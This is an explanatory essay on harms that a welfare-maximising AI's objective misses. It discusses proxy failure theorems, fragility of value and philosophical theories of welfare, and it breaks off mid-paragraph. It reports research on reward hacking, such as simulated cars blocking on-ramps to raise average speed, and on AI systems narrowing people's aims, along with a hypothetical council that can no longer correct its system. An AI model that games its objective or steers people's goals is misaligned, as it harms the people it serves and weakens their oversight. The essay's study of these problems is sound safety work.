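# Harms that a welfare-maximising AI's own objective cannot detect

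## What it means for an objective to miss a harm

An AI system that maximises human welfare needs a number to maximise, and no number covers everything that makes a life go well. The system might raise its number almost as high as possible and still leave people worse off in ways the number does not measure. For example, they might lose control of their own affairs, grow bored, or lose any shared sense of what is worth wanting. Critics of national income as a policy target made much the same complaint long before anyone considered using AI to maximise welfare.

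An imaginary town with 20,000 adult residents has an AI run its services. The AI sets the bus timetable, allots housing and school places, books clinic appointments and decides which roads to repair first. Its goal is to maximise average life satisfaction, and every adult rates their life from 0 to 10 once a month. The average rises from 7.4 in the first year to 9.3 six years later. For comparison, Finland came first in the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* with an average of 7.764 on a similar question.

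Over the same six years, the residents have stopped making important decisions. The elected council still meets, but it approves whatever the system proposes because its own amendments used to lower the score. Parents no longer choose schools because the system's placements turn out better than their choices did. Nobody forced these changes on the residents, and most would say they like them.

Perhaps nothing has gone wrong, and the residents have swapped some tiresome meetings for better lives. Or they may have lost something important and no longer notice. The score would be 9.3 in either case, so it can't show which happened. Anyone who wants to know needs other evidence, and has to say beforehand what they are looking for.

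The example has some basis in current policy and in proposals for AI. Over half of the countries in the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, have included survey measures of wellbeing in national initiatives that feed into planning and budgets, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge chatbot companies to offer an opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval.

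### Objectives, proxies and near-optimal worlds

An objective is the quantity that designers or users tell an AI system to make as large as possible. In the town, the objective is the average monthly answer. That average is a welfare metric, which is a number that stands for how well people's lives go. It is also a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what the town values.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that proxies can fall short in different ways. A proxy may include only some of the features that matter, include all of them but weigh them too crudely, or include none of them and merely tend to rise when they do. Any feature that matters but is not in the objective is an unmeasured attribute.

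An unregistered harm is a loss that leaves the objective's value unchanged or raises it. Proxy failure is the stronger claim that maximising the proxy ends up lowering the thing it stood for. The town could easily have an unregistered harm without proxy failure. If the residents lost their say over schools but gained twenty years of good health, the lost say would be an unregistered harm, and they might still be far better off on balance. Showing that the objective misses a harm is therefore not enough to show that the town should switch the system off.

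A near-optimal world is one in which the objective is close to its highest reachable value. Bereavement and illness may keep any real town below 9.5, in which case 9.3 is near-optimal even though the scale runs to 10. The term describes only the score on the metric, unlike the similar-sounding "near-best future". *Better Futures*, by the research group Forethought, defines that as a future with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. Whether a near-optimal world is also close to the best depends on how well the metric tracks value at high scores.

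### What the number could be

Life satisfaction is one of several possible measures of welfare. Income is the oldest and the easiest to collect, and using it assumes that people with more money can get more of what they want. Economists also infer welfare from people's choices, or from what they would pay for something. This covers goods with no market price, but it gives more weight to the preferences of rich people because they can pay more.

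Survey researchers ask people directly about their well-being. The OECD separates affect, meaning a person's feelings at or around a particular time, from life evaluation, a considered judgement of one's life or some part of it. It treats eudaimonia as a further component, which includes competence, autonomy, personal growth and the sense that what one does is worthwhile. The survey questions below come from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which gives national statistics offices exact wordings to use. The first two questions are only illustrations.

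| Family | Sample question | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Income | What was your household's income after tax last year? | Illustrative |
| Choices and willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay each month to keep the evening bus? | Illustrative |
| Affect | "How about worried?" (yesterday; 0 = not at all, 10 = all of the time) | OECD |
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" (0–10) | OECD |
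| Eudaimonic scales | "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life." (0 = disagree completely, 10 = agree completely) | OECD |

The town's AI would act differently depending on which family of measures it maximised. If the objective were income, it might fill residents' evenings with overtime. If it were affect, the AI might remove every source of worry, including the worries that come with raising children or standing for election. The eudaimonic question comes closest to measuring the residents' loss of decisions, and a falling score would be a useful warning. But it measures whether people feel able to do what they value, so a resident who has come to value only what the system provides could truthfully answer 10 even after losing those decisions.

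### Four ways a harm goes unregistered

The simplest way for an objective to miss a harm is omission, where the loss is not an input to the objective. The town surveys only its own residents, so when a new timetable strands the cleaners who commute in from the next valley, the score does not change. Life satisfaction omits less than income does, because respondents can take into account anything they care about, though only if they know about it.

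Absorption happens as a person forms their answer. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluative wellbeing, which includes life satisfaction, as a judgement people usually reach by comparing their circumstances with their own standards. If their standards drop along with their circumstances, their answer stays the same. For example, a mother who loses her say over her daughter's school may resent it in the first year and lower her life satisfaction rating from 9 to 7. By the third year she no longer expects a say, and her rating has returned to 9.

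Several things could have happened to her. Her feelings may have drifted back towards their earlier level after a lasting change, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. She may instead mean something different by a 9 than she used to, which is called scale norming. Or her wants may have shrunk to fit the options left to her. Such wants are called adaptive preferences, and satisfying them tells us little about her welfare. All three explanations produce the same scores, but they differ in how much harm remains. If her feelings have recovered, part of the harm is over, whereas if only her use of the scale has changed, all of it remains.

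Averaging hides a loss that is too small or too local to move the mean. The system closes a day centre that forty people depend on and spends the money on quicker repairs for everyone else, and the score goes up. The mean could be 9.3 even if 7 per cent of the town, 1,400 people, answered 0, so long as everyone else answered 10. The OECD advises statisticians to publish the share of people who score 4 or below alongside the average. In the town, that share could reach nearly 12 per cent, about 2,300 people, without pulling the mean below 9.3.

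Delay means that the harm arrives after the measurement. Residents who never draw up a budget or settle a dispute gradually forget how, and they find this out ten years later, when the system fails for a week. Anderson and colleagues describe the same pattern in chatbots. Developers train chatbots on people's judgements of single replies or sessions, but users come to over-rely on them and grow less confident in their own abilities over many conversations.

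An objective can miss a single loss in more than one of these ways, and it helps to know which because the remedies differ. Surveying the commuters would fix the problem in the bus timetable example. Absorption is harder to fix, because asking the same people the same question more often doesn't help.

### Agency, boredom and anomie

Agency is a person's real power to choose and to affect what happens, which is different from feeling in control. A councillor who presses a button marked "approve" may feel fully in charge of a decision that would have gone ahead anyway. Chan and colleagues also consider whether people stay free of dependence in the long run. On that view, even though the townspeople handed over their decisions willingly, it also matters whether they could take them back.

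*The meaning of boredom* quotes a standard definition from psychology: "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". Elpidorou (2014), in *The bright side of boredom*, argues that this unpleasantness is useful because it warns people that what they are doing does not fulfil them and pushes them towards something else. The town's AI could relieve a resident's boredom by helping them find something worth doing, or by supplying enough light entertainment to dull the feeling. Either might raise the score, but the second would leave the resident without a satisfying activity and without the feeling that warns them to look for one.

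Anomie is the sociologist Émile Durkheim's term for a condition in which people can no longer rely on shared norms to know what to want or when they have enough. In *Suicide* (1897), he argued that human wants, unlike those of animals, have no natural limit, so society has to set one through a rough common understanding of what people in each position may fairly hope for. When conditions change quickly, that understanding breaks down and takes time to rebuild, and in the meantime people's desires exceed anything that could satisfy them. Durkheim thought sudden prosperity could cause this as well as disaster, through what he called "beneficent but abrupt transitions". A town's climb from 7.4 to 9.3 in six years is a transition of this kind.

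Some of these losses are easier for a survey to detect than others. Boredom is unpleasant by definition, so a question about yesterday's feelings should reveal it unless something has numbed it. Anomie, as Durkheim describes it, is a wretched state in which nothing satisfies for long, so a town averaging 9.3 can contain much of it only if few people suffer from it or the worst is still to come. Lost agency may not hurt at all, which makes it the hardest of the three to detect. It is also the most open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about whether a loss that nobody feels is a harm.

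### An obedient system

The town's system does what it was told, whereas much of the concern about advanced AI is about systems that pursue goals their makers never intended and seek power over people to reach them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two gaps, one between what people intended and the objective they wrote down, and another between that objective and what the system does. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper argues that the second gap never closes completely in realistic settings, so the town is an idealisation. The example assumes that there is no second gap, so anything that still goes wrong must come from the objective.

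Social media platforms optimise for clicks and time spent, so if outrage holds attention, their systems end up promoting it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) attributes this to the objective rather than to a lack of intelligence in the optimiser, because the objective's time horizon is too short and it leaves out too many of the people it affects. In the terms used above, these problems are delay and omission.

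The town's AI holds a great deal of power, which it acquired because each transfer raised the score. It would give any of that power back if doing so raised the score further. Inspectors looking for deception or resistance to being switched off would find neither.

### Why closeness to the maximum matters

Nobody expects a proxy to be perfect, and a slightly inaccurate one sounds like a slight problem. Under one condition it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which carries over to the town. Let S be the score a plan would produce and V the real value of residents' lives under it, on the same scale, and suppose that S and V never differ by more than ε for any plan the AI could choose. Call the plan with the highest score *a* and the plan that is really best *b*. Then

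V(*b*) ≤ S(*b*) + ε ≤ S(*a*) + ε ≤ V(*a*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the error is limited, and the middle step holds because no plan scores higher than *a*. If the score is never off by more than half a point, the town loses at most one point of real value by choosing the plan with the highest score.

It is hard to check that the score is right for any plan, because people can compare it with other signs of a good life only in places that exist, and even Finland averages below 8 out of 10. The same paper warns that an error which looks small on tested cases may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. Search makes this worse because it favours plans whose scores are too high. The highest-scoring plan among thousands is more likely than one picked at random to owe part of its score to error.

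At 7.4, the system could raise satisfaction by fixing things that everyone agreed were broken. By 9.3, most of those repairs are done. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) argue in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that when resources are limited, a system can trade away whatever its objective leaves out to get more of what the objective includes. The last few tenths of a point may come from such trades.

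### What would count as evidence

The claim that an objective misses a harm can become impossible to refute, because a pessimist can attribute any high welfare score to adaptation and any low one to harm. One can test the claim by naming a second measure in advance, such as health, competence when the system is unavailable, or regret some years later, and checking whether it diverges from the welfare score.

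Evidence would support the worry if it showed a welfare metric holding steady or rising while the second measure got worse, especially if the effort to raise the metric caused the decline. It would also support the worry if residents had been told in full which decisions they no longer make, had a real chance to make them again, and chose to give up some satisfaction to do so.

A finding that people reliably report lower satisfaction soon after losing agency would be the strongest evidence against the worry that an AI maximising satisfaction cannot detect this harm. The AI would then have a reason to hand decisions back, and its objective would protect agency without including it. Evidence that people with few decisions to make did as well as everyone else on every measure tried, including years later, would also count against the worry.

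Evidence from people who are unemployed, retired or suddenly rich can show whether a happiness score can miss a given kind of loss, and roughly how often it does. But nobody has been pushing these people's scores towards the maximum, so any estimate of the loss at a score of 9.3, whether high or low, is an extrapolation.

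## Mathematical results on maximising an incomplete objective

Suppose a town uses staff time to keep parents involved in school placements. If the town's score doesn't count that involvement, an AI that maximises the score has a reason to end it and use the time elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this reasoning into a model, and researchers have since disputed how much follows from it.

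In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. In the town, these might include happiness, health and residents' say over schools. True utility is the real value of a state and depends on all the features. The system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them. Raising any feature takes more resources, and states that need more than a fixed amount are out of reach. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

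Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The best the site can do is 5 on each, for a true utility of 20. If the system instead maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a true utility of about 14. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, ending below its starting level whichever two features the proxy includes.

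### Why unmeasured attributes fall to their floors

The model's basic result, Theorem 1, is that if the system settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every unmeasured attribute has its lowest possible value in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the town has reached the highest possible score while parents still have some say over schools, which takes up staff time. If the town cuts that time by an hour, the score stays the same because it doesn't include parents' say. The town can then use the hour for something that raises the score, even slightly. This takes no more staff time than before, so the original score wasn't the highest possible. The same argument works for any unmeasured attribute above its floor.

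The proof does not depend on the size of the loss. The AI cuts the hour of consultation even if doing so raises its score by only a thousandth of a point.

The objective includes residents' say over schools to the extent that they consider it when rating their lives. Theorem 1 applies only to the part of the loss that their ratings do not reflect.

Reducing an omitted feature to its minimum isn't always bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. In one of Neth's examples, two features *x* and *y* can add up to at most 5, and *y* is worth twice as much as *x*. A system that maximises *y* alone leaves *x* at zero, which is also the best possible use of the resources.

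### A worked example

Another of Neth's examples has two features, happiness and beauty. Replace beauty with agency, and let *x* be happiness and *y* agency. Neither can fall below zero, true utility is *x* + *y*, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each further unit of either feature requires twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has 3.32 units of each, a total of 6.64. A system that maximises happiness alone reaches *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, a total of 4.25.

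Whether that is worse than doing nothing depends on where the town started. If it began with 3 of each, its total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, its total rises from 4 to 4.25, even though it has lost all its agency.

Neth compares only the start and the end. The same limit also determines the best total the town can have if the system stops before reaching the maximum.

| Happiness, as a share of its maximum | Most agency still possible | Best total | Agency lost per further unit of happiness |
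|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 3.32 | 6.64 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.55 | 6.37 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 1.85 | 5.88 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 0.63 | 4.84 | 11.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.25 | 19.0 |

About two thirds of the loss comes in the last 5 per cent because, as the final column shows, the town gives up one unit of agency for each unit of happiness at the best state but 19 units at the very end. A town that started with 3 of each breaks even at *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, which is 94 per cent of the maximum. Up to that point the system can leave the town better off than it started, but beyond it the town is always worse off.

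The pattern depends on each extra unit of a feature using more resources than the last. If every unit used the same amount, agency would trade for happiness one for one and the total would stay the same throughout. The amount doesn't have to double, though. With two features and the website's sum-of-squares limit, 63 per cent of the loss comes in the last 5 per cent.

These totals are also the best available at each level, and the objective does not make the system choose them. At 95 per cent, the system could leave agency anywhere between 0 and 1.85.

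### When maximising is worse than doing nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger theorem, which gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every incomplete proxy to be dangerous. A proxy is dangerous here if, for any level of true utility, however low, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to that level when the floor of an unmeasured attribute is low enough. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for any level of true utility, the states that reach it within the resource limits, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that either exceed the resource limits or fall below that level.

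One of Neth's two objections is that the floors may not be low enough. The worked example satisfies Compactness, but the town that starts with 2 of each ends up better off, because agency reaches zero before the losses outweigh the gains.

Compactness rules out any true utility that has a lowest possible value. If that value is 0, every feasible state has a utility of at least 0, so the collection for that level contains them all. That collection is unbounded, because without lower limits the features can fall indefinitely. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the town if the real value of residents' lives runs from 0 to 10, as their ratings do. But the proxy can still fail when value has a minimum. If you squeeze *x* + *y* onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, the system still ends up with no agency and the town is still worse off than at (3,3).

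Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that wherever true utility is highest, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, a system that maximises the proxy then never reaches the best state. Actual Balance requires that some unmeasured attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse off than doing nothing. The town that starts at (3,3) satisfies both conditions, while the town that starts at (2,2) satisfies only Minimal Balance.

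Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states and Actual Balance only a ranking, so both require less precision about value than Compactness does. Neth defends Actual Balance by appealing to Chesterton's Fence, the principle that you shouldn't remove a fence until you know why somebody put it up. The present state of the world probably has some merit, so a system that can't measure everything shouldn't change it radically.

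Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it supports, though. It amounts to assuming that no gain in happiness could make up for losing all of some other good. Someone who thinks the residents' lost decisions matter little will reject it, and the mathematics gives them no reason to change their mind.

In the worked example, if a unit of agency is worth less than a nineteenth of a unit of happiness, giving up all agency is best, and Minimal Balance fails. The town at (3,3) ends up worse off only if a unit of agency is worth more than about 0.42 units of happiness. For the town at (2,2), the threshold is about 1.12. The worry about agency therefore doesn't require agency to matter more than happiness, at least in a town that starts with a fair amount of both.

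### Attributes that cost the metric nothing

Theorem 1 assumes that every unmeasured attribute uses up resources that could otherwise raise the proxy score, but some attributes don't. For example, opening council meetings with questions from the public might use no such resources and have no effect on the score. Many states then share the top score, and the objective gives the system no reason to prefer one to another. Neth suggests judging a proxy in such cases by the worst of the tied states, or assigning probabilities to what the system will do.

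Suppose happiness and agency in the worked example had separate budgets, each allowing up to 4.25. Maximising happiness would then leave the total anywhere from 4.25 to 8.50. A town that started at (3,3) would be worse off if its final level of agency were below 1.75. If every level of agency were equally likely, this would happen about 41 per cent of the time, whereas it happens every time when the two features compete.

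In practice, the level of agency would depend on how the system searches and what it does by default. A system that changed only what it needed to would leave agency at 3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a system efficient if it reduces unmeasured attributes only to gain something on the proxy. They show that, unless a system is assumed to be efficient, it could destroy any amount of an unmeasured attribute while gaining almost nothing on the proxy. Anyone guarding against the worst case would then have to switch it off at once. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, expects optimisers to "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Theorem 1 supports this for attributes that compete with the proxy, but not for attributes that can be preserved without lowering it.

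Agency could also help produce happiness. Parents may know things about their children that the system doesn't, so letting them choose could lead to better placements and higher scores. The system would then protect their choice as long as it helped. The mathematics can't determine which of these cases applies to a real town.

### Objectives that are almost right

A town might try to avoid the problem by testing its objective thoroughly before using it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate an objective must be for such a test to rule out catastrophe. They call an objective catastrophic if a powerful enough optimiser pursuing it will drive real value to its lowest possible level.

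In one of their examples, an AI controls two railway switches, which can be set in four ways. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth 0 because it makes two trains collide. An objective could match the first three ratings but give the collision a 1. An AI maximising that objective would make the trains collide, even though the objective is right about three of the four settings. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, so an objective that is wrong only about the worst one could pass a test that allows one error per million settings.

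Cross and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the number of possible states is finite and people consider none of them perfect, a single wrongly rated state is enough to make an objective catastrophic. If people consider many states perfect, the test can allow more errors, because a catastrophic objective must also rate all of those states wrongly. In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out catastrophic objectives, however small the errors it allows, because one can always take the correct ratings and add a spike at the worst state so narrow that the test almost never samples it.

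The proofs show only that catastrophic objectives exist. Cross and colleagues say the spike is not a particularly natural objective, and they don't estimate how often training would produce one. A life satisfaction survey seems unlikely to give the highest score to the worst town imaginable. Its errors would probably be broader and milder, such as scores that are too high wherever people have lowered their standards.

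Another of their results, which is closer to the town's situation, concerns objectives that include every feature but weigh the features wrongly. A system maximising such an objective ends at a state where no feature can rise unless another falls. However, any such state, including the one people like least, can result from some objective of this kind. An AI that runs a restaurant and values both meals served and customers' satisfaction could still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Averaging has a similar weakness, because the score includes everybody but can give too little weight to a large loss for a few people.

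In the worked example, the system still reduces agency to zero if the objective gives it less than a nineteenth of its proper weight. If the objective gives agency a quarter of its proper weight, the system stops at *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, a total of 6. Even this crude weighting avoids nearly three quarters of the loss, which counts against reading the existence proofs as evidence that every imperfect objective is nearly as bad as the worst.

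Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a stronger claim. Under certain conditions, they argue, virtually any fixed objective that judges outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system pursuing it is capable enough. Here catastrophe means falling below a safety threshold that is no higher than what an untrained, ineffectual system would achieve. To avoid it, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want:

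bits needed ≥ D / p.

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary objective would lead to. Dividing by *p* accounts for the need for fallback plans. If the system can rarely reach any given outcome, the objective has to identify many acceptable ones.

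This minimum can be modest. Suppose *p* is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, and an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.01. The objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues think realistic figures are far higher. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might need millions or billions of them.

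The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells us nothing about the value of any other. This describes welfare poorly, because two towns that differ by one bus route have nearly the same value. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the minimum requirement is likely to stay very large. But if a system can reliably reach some broad group of similar outcomes, such as towns much like today's, *p* is large and the minimum requirement shrinks. The result is therefore most worrying for systems that can remake the world in ways nobody has described.

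They also prove that limited optimisation can do good, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers supply, there is some objective and some degree of optimisation that improves on the untrained system, provided that some of the policies that look equally good in advance are better than others.

### Correlated proxies

People often choose a proxy because it has so far risen and fallen with what they value. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a measure that is positively correlated with true value across the situations that a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, leads to. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy achieves less true value than the base policy did.

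One of their simulations has a few self-driving cars in traffic that consists mostly of human drivers. The designers want to reduce total commuting time and use average speed as the proxy, which works well for ordinary driving. A system that maximised average speed learned to make its cars block the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps were stuck. Total commuting time was about 25 times as high as under the base policy.

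The same thing happened in the other four settings, which were a simulated pandemic, insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, a language model trained on a learned measure of human preferences, and a simple grid world. In all five, the proxy was correlated with true value under the base policy, but maximising it without restraint left true value lower than before.

Cars hardly ever stop for good on a ramp in ordinary traffic, so the original correlation held no information about what would happen if they did. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true improvement that takes this into account:

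true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, *r* is the correlation, and χ² measures how far the system's situations differ from those of the base policy. For example, if *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, true value rises by at least half a standard deviation when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the bound is negative, so the proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement. If the system reaches situations that never occur under the base policy, there is no bound.

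Life satisfaction is a correlated proxy if people who rate their lives highly also tend to have good health, real choices and close relationships. Surveys can establish this correlation only for the kinds of lives people already lead, which don't include life in a town averaging 9.3. Neth suggests that Theorem 1 explains why such correlations break down, since it holds even if the features the proxy measures have no value themselves. If the features that matter compete with those for resources, maximising the proxy reduces the features that matter, even if both used to rise together.

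### Satisfying intentions by narrowing them

In these models a system reduces agency to free up resources. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes another way a system could reduce agency. If a system does what people intend but can also influence what they intend, it does better by narrowing their aims, because people with a few predictable aims are easier to satisfy than people with many changeable ones.

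They argue that people may not notice when a system has steered their goals. According to one prominent theory, people feel in control when an action has the result their brain predicted. This feeling is usually a good guide to whether you caused an event, but not to where your goal came from. A mother who asks for a particular school and gets it will feel in control, even if the system steered her towards asking for it.

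Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the total value of the goals open to a person in the future, taking into account how achievable each goal is. On that definition alone, a large gain in one goal could offset the loss of several others, so they add a penalty whenever a goal loses value.

In the simulations, a person repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. In the simplest version, one option gives a reward of 1 every time, and the others give 4, 10 or 100 with chances of 25, 10 and 1 per cent. An AI that only watches the choices and learns from the rewards should rate each option best a quarter of the time. Over ten runs, it rated the four options best 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time.

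They then let the value of each option drift at random. Without an AI, the person kept using all four. Next they added an AI that recommended whichever option it judged most valuable and raised that option's value by a two-hundredth of the size of the random influence. After 10,000 steps the person was choosing only one option. The total reward was also considerably higher than without the AI, so the result would count as a success under an objective that included only rewards.

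Small nudges add up when their direction stays constant, and 10,000 of them total 50 times the size of one random step. Random steps mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically move a value by no more than about 100 times the size of one step. An AI that kept to its first estimate of the person's values still narrowed the choices, but by less. A hard limit on how much value any option could lose kept all four in use.

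The simulations show that a truthful AI with no hidden goals can narrow people's choices. They don't support the paper's claim that such systems will inevitably do so, because the programmers gave the AI the power to change what options are worth. They also don't model the feeling of control. That part of the argument depends on psychological research showing that people can feel in control when they aren't, but this research doesn't establish that the feeling would last through years of shrinking options.

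### What the theorems assume

The result about floors applies only where there are real trade-offs, and a town that uses its resources badly may not face them yet. If happiness and agency both start at 2, the system can raise them together until both reach 3.32. It could instead raise happiness to 4, 94 per cent of its maximum, without reducing agency below 2. How soon people start to lose agency as the score rises therefore depends on how much waste there was at the start. Nobody knows the highest score a real town could reach, so nobody can tell how close 9.3 is to it.

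Theorem 1 also describes only where the system ends up. As Neth points out, it gives no indication of how long that takes, and it assumes that only the optimisation changes the world. A system that controls only the buses and the clinics may never be able to push every unmeasured attribute to its minimum.

Finally, the proofs apply to an objective that nobody corrects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the damage can be avoided if the system holds unmeasured attributes at their current levels, or if people keep updating the proxy to cover what matters most at the time. Marklund and colleagues likewise assume that the designers set the objective before the system learns about its environment. Stopping the optimisation early would also help, as would a quantilizer, which picks from among the better options instead of the best.

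Updating the proxy or stopping in time requires someone to notice that things are getting worse. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, so they may not be able to tell. Even if someone in the town noticed, the council would have to change the objective, and it now approves whatever the system proposes.

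## Philosophical arguments about harms that nobody reports

If the town's residents feel well, rate their lives at 9.3 and would refuse to go back, it is hard to see how anyone has harmed them. In the mathematical models, the value of agency was an assumption. A sceptic can set that value to zero whenever nobody minds the loss, and the system then does nothing wrong by letting agency fall to its minimum. More surveys won't settle the disagreement, because both sides can agree on every answer the residents would give.

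In *Death*, Nagel (1970) traces the sceptic's position to the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Taken strictly, the saying means that a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back has suffered no misfortune if he never feels the effects. Nagel thinks this is backwards. People suffer when they discover a betrayal because it was already bad for them.

Nagel's main example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining desires. Most people would call this a severe misfortune for the man himself, even though he doesn't mind it and nobody pities an actual infant in the same condition. Nagel concludes that some harms lie in the contrast between a person's life and the life he could have had, so an observer who examined only his present state would not find them.

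The town's AI resembles the custodian, but the residents have lost much less than the injured man. They can still read, argue and fall in love, whereas Nagel admits some doubt about whether the man still exists. People may pity him because he lost mental abilities that the residents still have.

Nagel also leaves open how real a possibility must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death adds that it would be silly to call someone harmed for lacking Superman's powers. A woman who once chose her son's school has lost that choice, but her granddaughter, born in the fifth year of the system, never had it, so her case depends on whether a life with such choices was ever open to her. Oddly, the case that younger residents are missing anything therefore weakens as the arrangement lasts longer and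 becomes harder to reverse.

Some philosophers accept an experience requirement: two lives can differ in welfare only if they feel different to the people living them. These philosophers can explain the betrayal case by its indirect effects. In an example from the podcast Mortality Matters, a secretly unfaithful spouse may grow cold, and the victim suffers from the coldness without knowing its cause. In the town, such effects might lower the score. The dispute is about losses that never change anyone's experience.

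Intuitions about harms that people never experience are not very stable. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, notes that people without philosophical training answer confidently when asked whether an event they never experience can make their lives worse, but often contradict themselves when asked about an insult made behind their backs.

### What three theories of welfare imply for the town

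The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three groups of theories about what makes a life good for the person living it. One of these, hedonism, holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham thought a pleasure's value depended mainly on its duration and intensity. Under hedonism, losing the power to make decisions harms the residents only through what they feel, and if the council meetings were tedious, ending them was a gain.

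A hedonist could still distrust the town's score, because it measures life satisfaction and not affect. John Stuart Mill's version of hedonism allows a further complaint, since he held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and the pleasure of running one's own affairs might be one of the better ones. Critics reply that if something other than pleasantness makes a pleasure better, the theory is no longer hedonism.

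Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want. Believing that they have it is not enough. A councillor who wants to govern and wrongly thinks that pressing "approve" counts as governing is therefore worse off than he realises. A neighbour who has stopped caring about government has no frustrated desire, so the same loss does her no harm.

Simple desire theories measure welfare by adding up satisfied desires, so they have trouble with desires that are too easy to create. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which another dose satisfies. These theories would count addiction to this drug as an improvement. An AI that taught residents to want small, predictable things and then supplied them would raise the total in the same way. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to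 what people want for their lives as a whole.

That does not resolve the case of the orphan monk, who entered a monastery as a small child. He turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either life. Residents who grew up under the system are in a similar position. One remedy is to ask what they would want if they knew all the facts. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a desire theory can count only desires that people actually have. On such a theory, restoring the residents' elections would not benefit them if they still didn't want elections, even if they would have wanted them when better informed.

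According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Many lists include autonomy. If autonomy is on the list, the residents are worse off in that respect however happy they are, though we can't tell from the list alone how much worse.

Critics usually complain that such lists are élitist. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them. But on that theory, a resident who is indifferent to autonomy loses nothing by lacking it. Another answer is to separate what is good for people from what anyone may force on them. Someone can believe that the residents would live better if they governed themselves and still oppose making them do it.

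Of all the theories, L. W. Sumner's gives the town's objective the most support, because it defines welfare as satisfaction with one's own life. But Sumner requires the satisfaction to be informed and autonomous, and a rating from 0 to 10 doesn't show whether it is. If the system shaped what residents expect, or if they don't know which decisions they have lost, some of the satisfaction behind their 9.3 may not count as welfare.

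### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument that welfare depends on more than how life feels. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel, while you float in a tank and believe it is all real. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it, and if they are right to refuse, hedonism is false.

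The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. In a 2010 paper, described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, he reversed the question by asking students whether they would leave if they learned they had always been in a machine. One group read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third got no description of their real life.

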